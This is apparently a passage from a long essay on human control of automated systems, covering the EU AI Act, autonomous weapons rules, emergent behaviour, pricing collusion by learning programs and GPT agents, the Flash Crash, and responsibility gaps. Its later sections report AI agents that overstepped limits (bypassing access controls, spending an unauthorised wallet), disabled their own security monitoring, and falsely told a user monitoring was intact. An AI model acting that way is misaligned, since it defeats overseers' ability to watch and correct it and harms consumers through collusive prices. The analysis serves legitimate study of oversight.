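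Some of this openness was reasonable, because a separate box for each answer let students tell the researchers something without telling the bulletin's readers. Of the 36 students who had to tick a box to publish an answer, 10 published nothing. When Brandimarte and colleagues counted answers that students had not agreed to publish as unanswered, this group no longer answered more questions than the group without boxes. Students who had to tick a box to forbid publication still did, but leaving a box empty counted as agreeing to publish. The single box is better evidence for the researchers' hypothesis. Everyone who saw it ticked it, so their answers were as public as those of the group without boxes, yet they answered considerably more questions.

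The reverse can also happen. In 2006 Facebook began to show users their friends' latest activities on the front page. Many users protested, although they could already find this information on each friend's profile. Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that the protest was partly rational, because information is less exposed when it takes effort to find. They suggest that the feature also made people notice a lack of control that already existed.

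All three experiments used students, and the scenarios were about publication, not machines that act. Still, the pattern should worry designers of permission settings for automated systems. A person who can decide in detail what to give a system may pay less attention to what the system does with it.

### Whether more control is better

Averill reviewed research on stress and found that even real control can do harm. His best-known example is a 1958 study of "executive monkeys", which developed ulcers while they worked to avoid shocks. The study is weak evidence because the experimenters did not assign the monkeys to their roles at random. Averill also cites the psychologist John Furedy, who found that researchers emphasised evidence that people like having warning signals and ignored evidence that they don't.

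In 1989 the psychologist Jerry Burger reviewed cases in which people react badly to more control or give it up. Giving it up is often sensible. A patient who lets a nurse draw her blood gives up behavioural control, but the nurse is more likely to find the vein. The patient probably still wants to be able to tell the nurse to stop.

More direct control can also make a machine less safe. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, uses an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a passenger on a motorway tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car obeys every order at once, it may cause a crash. A better design would let the passenger end the journey but leave the car to find a safe place to stop.

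Nyholm also questions whether control is good in itself. He thinks self-control may be, because many philosophers treat it as a virtue or a part of dignity. In his view, control over another adult is usually bad in itself, while control over a tool is typically good only for what it achieves, such as safety. He adds that a machine acting on a person's goals might count as an extension of that person, which would make controlling it a kind of self-control. But he worries that complete control over robots that look human would symbolise control over people.

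The worry about symbols has little to do with fridges or trading programs, but his question of who controls whom is more useful when a system observes or restricts people other than its operator. A manager who gains control over a system that tracks warehouse staff also gains control over the staff. Similarly, a driver's control over a speed limiter affects pedestrians. In a survey that Spiekermann cites, about 46% of respondents favoured a limiter that drivers can switch off, and about 35% favoured one that makes speeding impossible. These figures show which device people would like in cars, but a pedestrian has good reason to want the one that makes speeding impossible.

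### Judging a system by its users' answers

Felt control is worth measuring even when it is mistaken. People who believe that nothing they do will help may never try a switch that works. In Spiekermann's group discussions, some people thought that nobody could stop the spread of radio tags. A low rating of felt control can therefore reveal a problem with a system even when its controls work. The remedy might be a visible confirmation instead of another setting.

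A high rating is harder to interpret, because it could come from a good control, a choice that has no effect or an unusually confident group of users. One way to find out is to randomly give test users either a working control or a disconnected one. If both groups feel equally in control, the questionnaire is not measuring whether the control works. This would be safe with a simulated thermostat, but not with a car's brakes.

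Researchers can also check people's beliefs by asking what the system did yesterday and what it will do next, then comparing the answers with its records. In the evaluation of Xcel's thermostat programme, fewer than half of the customers surveyed after an event knew it had happened. The others could hardly have given an informed rating of their control over it. For behavioural control, the simplest test is to ask people to cancel an order and then see whether the shop delivers it.

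## What laws and weapons rules require of human control

The most detailed legal requirement for human control is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, rates borrowers or recognises faces. The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The deployer, which uses the system, must choose those people.

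### Article 14, clause by clause

The table lists the five abilities that overseers must have under *Article 14*, as given in the European Commission's official online edition. The example is a personnel officer who oversees a program that ranks applicants.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Kind of control | The personnel officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Cognitive | Notices that everyone from one school has dropped to the bottom |
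| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Cognitive | Knows that she tends to agree with the ranking |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Cognitive | Knows whether a score of 70 is a percentage or a rank |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Decisional | Invites an applicant whom the program put last |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Behavioural | Halts the program before it sends the rejections |

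Clause (b) is unusual because it concerns what the officer knows about herself. It is meant to protect the choice in clause (d). Clause (d) also includes some behavioural control, since she can't reverse a rejection without a way to withdraw the letter.

Clause (e) is more useful than a bare requirement for a stop button because it requires the system to halt in a "safe state". A ranking program can stop at any point, but a surgical robot may have to withdraw its instrument first. No clause requires the system to confirm that it has stopped, though the duty to enable monitoring in clause (a) probably covers this unless the fault also affects the display.

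The AI Act doesn't guarantee overseers two things they need for a real choice, enough time and the ability to refuse without consequences they can't bear. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time per case or protects someone who often overrides the system. An officer who has to clear 300 applications in a morning may override any of them, but she will read very few. Article 14 also gives control only to the deployer's staff. Applicants have to look for their rights in other laws, as the woman who was refused a loan because of her SCHUFA score did.

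### Two people for each face

Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

A second reviewer helps less if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer accepts 20% of false matches. If they err independently, both will accept only 4% of them. But suppose one false match in ten is a lookalike who fools everybody, and each reviewer independently accepts a ninth of the others. Each reviewer still accepts 20%, but both now accept about 11%. The second check also helps less if the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict, so "separately" is probably the most important word in the rule. The Act's preamble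 is rather lenient about this. One of the two may be the person operating the system, and it may be enough for the system to log the two checks separately.

The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the fields in which a false match is most likely to get someone detained. Two reviewers would catch more false matches than one, but they would also take more time and reject more correct matches.

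### When the rules start to apply

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit, education, biometrics and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The delay happened because technical standards were late and progress in setting up national authorities was slow. The new dates are fixed, so late standards alone won't move them again.

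The Commission's edition marks no changes to the wording of Article 14. But systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply must meet them only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a stricter rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A company could therefore buy a ranking program in November 2027 and use it for years without the program ever having to meet Article 14.

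### A task people may be unable to perform

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that as a result the policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems and shift the blame to the overseer.

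*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticizes Article 14 for neither acknowledging nor seriously addressing the complacency that accurate systems encourage. The charge that it doesn't acknowledge the problem is too harsh, since clause (b) mentions automation bias by name. But the essay seems right that Article 14 doesn't seriously address it, because the clause requires only awareness, and even training does little to prevent complacency.

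Defenders of Article 14 can answer that it places the main duty on the provider. If nobody can oversee a system effectively, the system fails the article's first paragraph, and the provider may not sell it for a high-risk use. The evidence about human weakness is then a reason to keep certain products off the market. This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on somebody testing whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily do this. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but to find out whether overseers would notice when to press it, she would have to watch them work on cases with known errors.

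Article 14(2) describes human oversight as a protection particularly against risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and training data quality, so the overseer isn't the only safeguard. Organisations already have some experience with oversight duties under the GDPR. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes the researcher Cornelia Kutterer, who suggests taking cues from that law. The GDPR requires human involvement in automated decisions to be "meaningful", which European data protection authorities take to mean that the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

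These replies are strongest when the overseer knows something the system doesn't, like the emergency staff who know that a patient doesn't speak the local language, and weak when she has only the system's output. Article 14 doesn't distinguish between the two situations.

### From "meaningful control" to "appropriate judgment"

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the separate debate about weapons, the usual phrase is "meaningful human control". It came from Article 36, a British campaign group, which in 2013 called on the British government to commit itself to such control over individual attacks. Control over each attack rules out a commander approving a week of attacks in general terms and leaving the rest to machines. To explain "meaningful", the group later gave the example of a person who lacks such control because she presses a fire button whenever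 a computer prompts her to, without understanding what is happening.

The phrase said nothing about what she would have to know or be able to do. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to fill this gap in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) with three elements:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful.
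- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

The first element is decisional control, the second is cognitive control and the third supports both. None of them requires that anyone be able to recall the weapon after launch. That omission was reasonable, because nobody can recall a bullet either, and Horowitz and Scharre warned against a standard so strict that soldiers had hardly ever met it, even with ordinary weapons. But a drone that searches an area for an hour before it attacks is different, because the situation can change in that time and the drone could be built so that someone can recall it.

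The United States avoids the word "control". Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". (Scharre led the group that drafted the first version, and Horowitz worked on the second at the Pentagon.) American officials have explained that exercising judgment does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. An officer on a warship exercises judgment by switching on a missile defence system for a dangerous stretch of water, and the system then fires by itself.

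The American phrase alone leaves out behavioural control. The directive's detailed rules require some, since operators must get feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?*, an AFP report from November 2026, describes the American phrase as still in use and quotes a French rear admiral on his country's equivalent, "appropriate control" by a military commander. The amount of control this requires varies with the system and the situation.

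### The UN text

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 128 countries that have ratified the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (Texas Public Radio, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent three years drafting possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December, defines these as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures such as these:

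- A human within a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon can't significantly change its mission by itself, including by learning while in use.
- People can deactivate it in time, "and/or" it can deactivate or destroy itself.
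- It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Because of the "and/or", a weapon that shuts itself down after an hour would satisfy the fourth measure even if nobody had a switch to turn it off. Automatic shutdown is a sensible safeguard, but it gives nobody behavioural control, since no person can act on the weapon during that hour.

The draft also leaves open when a person has to exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the group's chair asked countries whether "context-appropriate" allowed indirect control, exercised before the weapon selects its target. The definition settles part of this. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair distinguished between a particular enemy formation that soldiers have picked out and a whole class of targets. If soldiers choose only the class,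 such as tanks, and the weapon works out which tanks to attack, it counts as autonomous. The soldiers have then made a real decision, but not the decision about each individual attack that the campaigners of 2013 had asked for.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), changes demanded by states including Russia and the United States removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to ethical considerations and the design and development of weapons. The first four deletions mostly affect cognitive control, but part of it remains. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, the chair describes a requirement that people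 can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects.

Another seemingly trivial change concerns the placement of the word "human". A few days before the vote, Human Rights Watch urged countries in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) to attach it to both "judgment" and "control". In the transcripts, Türkiye's delegate and the chair both speak of control and human judgment, in that order. Grammatically, the control in that phrase may or may not have to be human. Human Rights Watch reads the final text as requiring human control, and few readers would interpret it differently, but engineers do use "control" for arrangements that involve no people.

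#### What Geneva decided

On 21 November 2026, the countries agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft them, but the countries have not decided whether the rules will be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. By Human Rights Watch's count, 76 states wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's members, which is a majority, but the convention requires consensus.

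### What each formula leaves out

| Formula | Cognitive control | Decisional control | Behavioural control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' demand, 2013 | Unspecified | Over each attack | Unspecified |
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Enough knowledge to judge legality | An informed, conscious decision | Training and testing, but no means of recall |
| US phrase | Only implied by "judgment" | An "appropriate" amount | Missing from the phrase, partly restored by the directive's details |
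| UN draft, December 2025 | Effects that users can anticipate | A human assesses legality | Deactivation by a person or by the weapon itself |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Limits, output and one's own bias | Non-use or override, with no minimum time | Intervention or a safe stop, with no required confirmation |

The weapons formulas are strongest on the decision to attack and weakest on what happens afterwards. This makes sense historically, because the law of war is mostly about the person who orders an attack. The AI Act demands behavioural control more strongly, probably because it covers systems that run for months under the same supervisor.

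None of the weapons formulas covers the whole problem, either. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the UN agenda leaves out programs that suggest targets to people, and that American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 war against Iran. If one team approved that many targets one after another around the clock, it would have about 86 seconds for each, though the real figure depends on how many teams shared the work. Programs that suggest targets aren't autonomous weapons under the UN definition because a person approves each target, however little time that person has.

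### Whether operators can have such control

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, doubts that better wording would help. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021), she argues that the technology itself gradually removes the operator's opportunity to exercise moral judgment. The system works faster than the operator can deliberate, and it presents the world as objects it has already classified. The operator can approve or reject a target, but the system has determined what counts as a target.

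Her argument is strong when applied to an operator who watches a screen and approves targets in real time, but weaker when applied to a commander who decides in advance, with time to think, that a weapon may attack only ships in a certain area until noon. Some difficulty remains, because the commander may still have relied on software to identify what was in the area. Still, the difference between the two cases suggests that rules should concentrate on decisions made before launch, as most of the measures in the UN draft do.

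### The case for a vague phrase

In *The many meanings of meaningful human control* (2023), Scott Robbins argues that people use the phrase "meaningful human control" as if its meaning were obvious, although they mean quite different things by it. Two governments can then both promise meaningful human control while one requires a person to approve every shot and the other requires only training. Designers also can't build or test a weapon against a requirement that nobody has defined precisely.

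There is still a good case for vague rules. A missile defence system on a ship and a drone over a town need different kinds of supervision, so a precise rule that suited one would probably be wrong for the other. Countries that disagree can also sign a vague text and continue from there. In November some delegations refused to "negotiate" rules but were willing to "develop" them, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and there might have been no decision without the change of wording.

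Laws often use open-ended terms, such as "reasonable care", and courts gradually work out what they mean. The EU's Court of Justice did this when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision, and it will be able to interpret "effectively overseen" in Article 14 too. There is no comparable court for autonomous weapons, and the governments that use them mostly interpret the terms themselves. Russia told the September meeting that states should determine the forms and methods of control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. But Austria warned that many different national interpretations could undermine international law.

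A list of concrete measures can partly make up for the lack of a court. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), accepted either "meaningful human control" or the UN's longer phrase because it considered the description more important than the term. It also wanted an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack such control, which the draft didn't contain. On this view, the deletions of September 2026 did more damage than the loss of the word "meaningful", because a government can satisfy almost any phrase if the text no longer requires its weapons to be predictable.

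## How behaviour that nobody planned arises in use

The UN draft on autonomous weapons calls for people to anticipate a weapon's effects, and Article 14 calls for overseers to understand a system's limits. Both depend on somebody being able to know beforehand what the system will do. That is often impossible with *emergent behaviour*, which is behaviour that nobody specified and that arises from learning, interaction between parts or use in new conditions.

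### Finding out by running the system

In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) described how a system can behave in surprising ways even though rules determine what each of its parts does next. An outcome is *weakly emergent* if it follows from the rules and the external conditions but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. The word "weakly" distinguishes this from the older idea that wholes have powers which the activity of their parts can't account for, an idea Bedau finds uncomfortably like magic.

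Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives if two or three were. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has only five living cells. As far as anyone knew when he wrote, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits in an area of 51 by 109 cells.

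Anyone who knows the rules and the starting pattern can predict the outcome with certainty, but only by working through every step. A simulation gives useful warning only if it runs faster than the real system and includes every outside event that will affect that system. For a system connected to the world, including those events is usually harder than running fast enough.

People can still learn a lot about emergent behaviour in general. Most random starting grids soon produce a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid. An observer can measure how often this happens by running many grids, though she usually can't tell whether a particular grid will produce one.

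*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection that Bedau's definition describes the limits of human knowledge rather than a feature of the world. Bedau disagrees because even a calculator with unlimited power would have to simulate a system to predict its behaviour. The dispute matters little for cognitive control, which is about what people know.

His definition is also very broad. He accepts that a knife's ability to slice bread might be weakly emergent from its molecules, even though the knife's maker planned it. The extra condition that nobody specified the behaviour is therefore worth keeping for automated systems. Emergent behaviour that meets this condition may still be harmless or useful.

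### Four sources, and who could have known

Behaviour is unpredictable *in principle* if nobody could predict it even with unlimited information and computing. It is unpredictable *in practice* if predicting it is possible but takes more information, time or computing than anyone has. It is unpredictable *only to the user* if the designers know what the system will do or could easily work it out, as with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX.

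The Game of Life is in one respect unpredictable in principle, because no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. But this result covers all patterns and an unlimited future, while a supervisor usually wants to know what one machine will do in the next few hours. The four main sources of emergent behaviour make that behaviour unpredictable mostly in practice rather than in principle.

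In *learning from data*, a developer specifies the training procedure, which produces the program's rules. After training, the developer can test the program on any input, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all, so its behaviour is unpredictable in practice. Users are even less able to predict it than the developer because they usually can't run large tests.

*Continued learning after release* is harder to deal with, because the version in use is no longer the version the developer tested. To predict next month's behaviour, the developer would have to know everything the program will encounter until then. Bedau calls outcomes in such open systems predictable only "in principle". In practice, nobody can predict them, not even the manufacturer.

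When behaviour comes from interaction between systems, each operator may understand its own program perfectly, but the result is unpredictable in practice because competitors keep their programs secret. Someone who had all the programs and their inputs could simulate the result.

*Use in untested conditions* can make even a simple program that never changes behave unexpectedly. The designers could have found the behaviour by testing those conditions, so it is unpredictable in practice only because they didn't think of them or didn't have time. If they did test them but didn't tell the user, the behaviour is unpredictable only to the user.

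OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks that showed new kinds of failure when some staff were allowed to use it. The company's tests before release had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests and closer monitoring before restoring limited access. On its alignment blog, it argues more generally that some failures will inevitably appear only once models are used in the full range of real situations. If so, better testing can reduce such surprises but not eliminate them.

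### Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Two shops that agree to keep prices high are breaking competition law in most countries. Economists have found that pricing programs can reach much the same result without any agreement, through learning and interaction.

The temptation to undercut normally keeps prices down. The main experiments use a simple market in which each unit costs the shop 1. If two shops charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first sells this many units per 100 potential customers:

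*q*₁ = 100 · e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1)

The competitive price, at which neither shop gains by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. A single owner of both shops would charge about 1.92. The table shows the profits calculated from the formula.

| Prices | First shop's profit | Second shop's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| First charges 1.60, second 1.92 | 40.5 | 17.3 |
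| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

A shop that undercuts its rival gains almost 7 in the first period. If the rival then retaliates and both end up charging 1.47, the first shop loses more than 11 in each period this lasts. High prices can therefore survive if each shop expects retaliation.

#### Learning by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two simple learning programs set prices in this market. Each program kept a table of estimates, *Q*, of how profitable each price would be in the long run, given both shops' last prices. With 15 possible prices, the table had 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated the entry for the price it had just charged:

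*Q*(new) = (1 − *α*) · *Q*(old) + *α* · (profit + *δ* · best *Q* in the new situation)

Here *α* is the speed of learning and *δ* is the weight on future profit. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually relied more on their tables. They could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate or gave them any information about the market.

The pricing programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. Across 10,000 combinations of settings, they gained on average 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly could have made over competition. When one program cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own for a while, and both then gradually raised their prices again.

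High prices alone could have meant that the programs had failed to learn. To check, Calvano and colleagues lowered *δ* from 0.95 to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered less, and the extra profit fell from over 80% to 16%. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish anyone, also made only modest extra profits. This is good evidence that retaliation kept the prices up.

The result fits Bedau's definition well. No theorem guarantees that two such programs will settle, so the researchers had to run them to find out. With typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its prices once an hour would need 97 years, although prices began to rise much earlier. Many economists therefore doubted that the finding applied to real shops.

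#### Language models do it faster

Large language models don't need so much practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in that same market. They told each agent in plain English to maximise long-run profit. In each of 300 periods, the agent received the recent prices and its own sales, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. Neither agent was told that its competitor was a machine, and again the agents could not communicate.

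Prices were above the competitive level by the end, and they depended on small differences in the wording of the instructions. One version repeated that profit mattered most, while the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The first led to considerably higher prices, with profits close to what a single owner would earn.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the first version with the newer GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive price. The extra profit was about 43% of the maximum by Calvano and colleagues' measure.

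Fish and colleagues also tested why prices stayed high. They reset earlier runs to a chosen period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran them again. The agents then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars in the notes does affect the price. The researchers tried to weaken this effect by telling agents to prefer early profits to later ones, which should make retaliation less of a threat. The average price hardly changed (1.685 compared with 1.689), and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often than before.

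Real markets have more sellers and more complicated customers. High prices might also not last. When an agent with the first instructions faced one with the second, the agent with the second set lower prices and earned more, so shops might gradually adopt instructions that make their agents compete harder. But agents in real markets may have more ways to coordinate. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents that could communicate did so to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another experiment in which language-model agents divided a market between them without direct communication.

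#### What the shopkeeper still controls

Cognitive control fails first. A shopkeeper can see every price her agent sets, but not that a price is high because her agent and a competitor's are both avoiding cuts that could start a price war. Asking the agent doesn't help much. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not. The shopkeeper's decisional control is also weaker than it looks, because she chooses the instructions without knowing how their wording will affect the agent's behaviour. Unlike her customers, she still has behavioural control, because she can cap the price or switch the agent off and see the effect at once.

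### The Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share indexes that had already lost more than 4% that day fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. A few shares briefly traded for a cent, and others for $100,000. The crash came largely from the interaction of many programs, most of which seem to have worked as designed. In 2012, by contrast, Knight Capital lost control of a single faulty program.

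The two US market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report that September. It begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. Volume therefore rose although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts, and the fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

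Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within a minute. That adds *k* to the volume, so the program sells another 0.09*k* contracts in the next minute. If *k* is 5, the program ends up selling almost twice as fast as it would if its own contracts didn't count towards the volume. If *k* is above about 11, this loop would keep increasing its sales without any outside cause.

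The futures exchange had an automatic safeguard that paused trading for five seconds, after which prices there steadied and began to recover. But many firms' programs had paused automatically because prices looked abnormal, and while staff worked out whether to resume, some individual shares had almost no serious buyers.

#### Disagreement about the cause

CME, which runs the futures exchange, objected to the regulators' emphasis on one sale, noting that it was a small part of the day's trading and that more than half of it took place while prices were rising. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders. But he had used the technique on many other days without causing a crash, so it can hardly explain this one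 by itself.

The economist Andrei Kirilenko and his colleagues concluded in 2017 that the fast trading firms did not start the crash or change their trading pattern when prices fell. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen instead emphasise a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in line across related markets.

These explanations are largely compatible, because a result of interaction can require several causes together. The best way to find out which were necessary would be to rerun the afternoon without the fund's sale, or without Sarao. Fish and colleagues could run such tests on their simulated shops, but nobody can run them on a market whose participants keep their programs private.

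#### Control by each firm and control of the market

Cognitive control was also the first to fail in the Flash Crash. Traders saw prices collapse but couldn't tell whether the cause was terrible news, faulty data or one another's trading programs. The fund company had exercised decisional control in advance by choosing a rule without a price limit, but it could not have known how other programs would respond.

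Behavioural control remained mainly with individual firms. Each could stop trading, and many did, which made the market as a whole less stable. This illustrates Chin and colleagues' argument that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. The only quick action that helped the whole futures market was the exchange's five-second pause, which people had designed beforehand and a machine carried out.

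### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and publishing cases in which its AI models act without authorisation, coordinate with one another or evade oversight (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). By mid-October it had published 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). They include an agent that bypassed a government website's access controls to download data, and another that spent cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it. In both cases, the agent's written reasoning included the question of whether the action was permissible, and the agent then went ahead.

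Two further cases, which OpenAI published on 20 October, are closer to ordinary office work. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent repairing software on 3 October. During an earlier search of the company's chat history, it had received an instruction not to send messages. It took this to cover automatic alerts to the security team and switched them off. In the other case, dated 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's monitoring to match an example, then told the user that it had not removed it.

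The Standard's *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* notes that OpenAI did not rate these two incidents among its most severe. The published cases also do not show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company warns against using them to judge frequency.

#### OpenAI's explanation

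OpenAI says that the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pursued their tasks too stubbornly, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. It is also investigating whether its models tend to evade monitoring, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. The false denial is weak evidence of such a tendency, because agents also make false statements about their work when they have nothing to hide.

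Other explanations concern the conditions in which the agents learned and worked. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies largely blamed earlier break-ins on small operational mistakes that left agents with online access, and on very hard or impossible tasks that led agents to cheat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks training may have rewarded cheating. If an automated grader fails to detect cheating, the agent gets full marks and becomes more likely to cheat again. In the case of the government website, the grader marked some of the agent's answers as correct.

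How predictable the behaviour was depends on what explains it. Nobody could easily have foreseen that an instruction about chat messages would silence security alerts. But if Bengio is right, a developer could have expected some kind of cheating from the way it trained the agents. The difference between predicting a particular case and predicting a general tendency matters when people argue about responsibility.

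#### The order in which control failed

In the October cases, decisional control failed first. The person had asked for no messages, but nobody at OpenAI got to choose whether the alerts should stop. Cognitive control suffered next, because the alerts were one way the security team would have learned that something was wrong.

The loss of cognitive control can last for weeks or months. Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it weeks later. In mid-October, OpenAI published four incidents from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September.

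OpenAI kept behavioural control throughout, in the sense that it could still change its systems. It has blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, extended its monitoring, and begun to make the monitoring harder to disable. But it found out about the three June incidents long after the agents involved had finished, so it could only change what later agents would do.

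## Whether unpredictable behaviour can be under human control

Some automated systems do things that nobody asked for or foresaw, such as pricing programs that learn to keep prices high and agents that switch off security alerts. Some philosophers conclude that nobody controls such behaviour or deserves blame for the harm it does. They call this a *responsibility gap*.

A hypothetical robot delivers meals along the pavement. The designer, a manufacturer, built it to keep learning after the sale and to favour whatever speeds up delivery. The operator, a courier firm, runs fifty of these robots in one town and knows that they learn. The user is a customer who taps "fastest delivery" on her phone. In its sixth week, one robot learns to save ninety seconds by crossing the exit ramp of a car park. It does this forty times without incident, and nobody at either company knows about the shortcut.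 The next time, a cyclist on the ramp swerves to avoid the robot and breaks her wrist.

### The argument that nobody is in control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to weapons. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they had control over it.
2. Control over an act requires the ability to foresee it and to influence it.
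3. When a machine learns in use, nobody can foresee or influence its particular acts.
4. So nobody controls those acts.
5. So nobody deserves blame for them.

Matthias takes his idea of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. To be responsible, people must know the relevant facts (cognitive control) and be able to choose freely among alternatives on the basis of those facts (decisional control). With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the buyer through the manual, which describes what the machine will do. A candle needs no written manual because people know how candles behave, so someone who burns her house down with a candle is responsible. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

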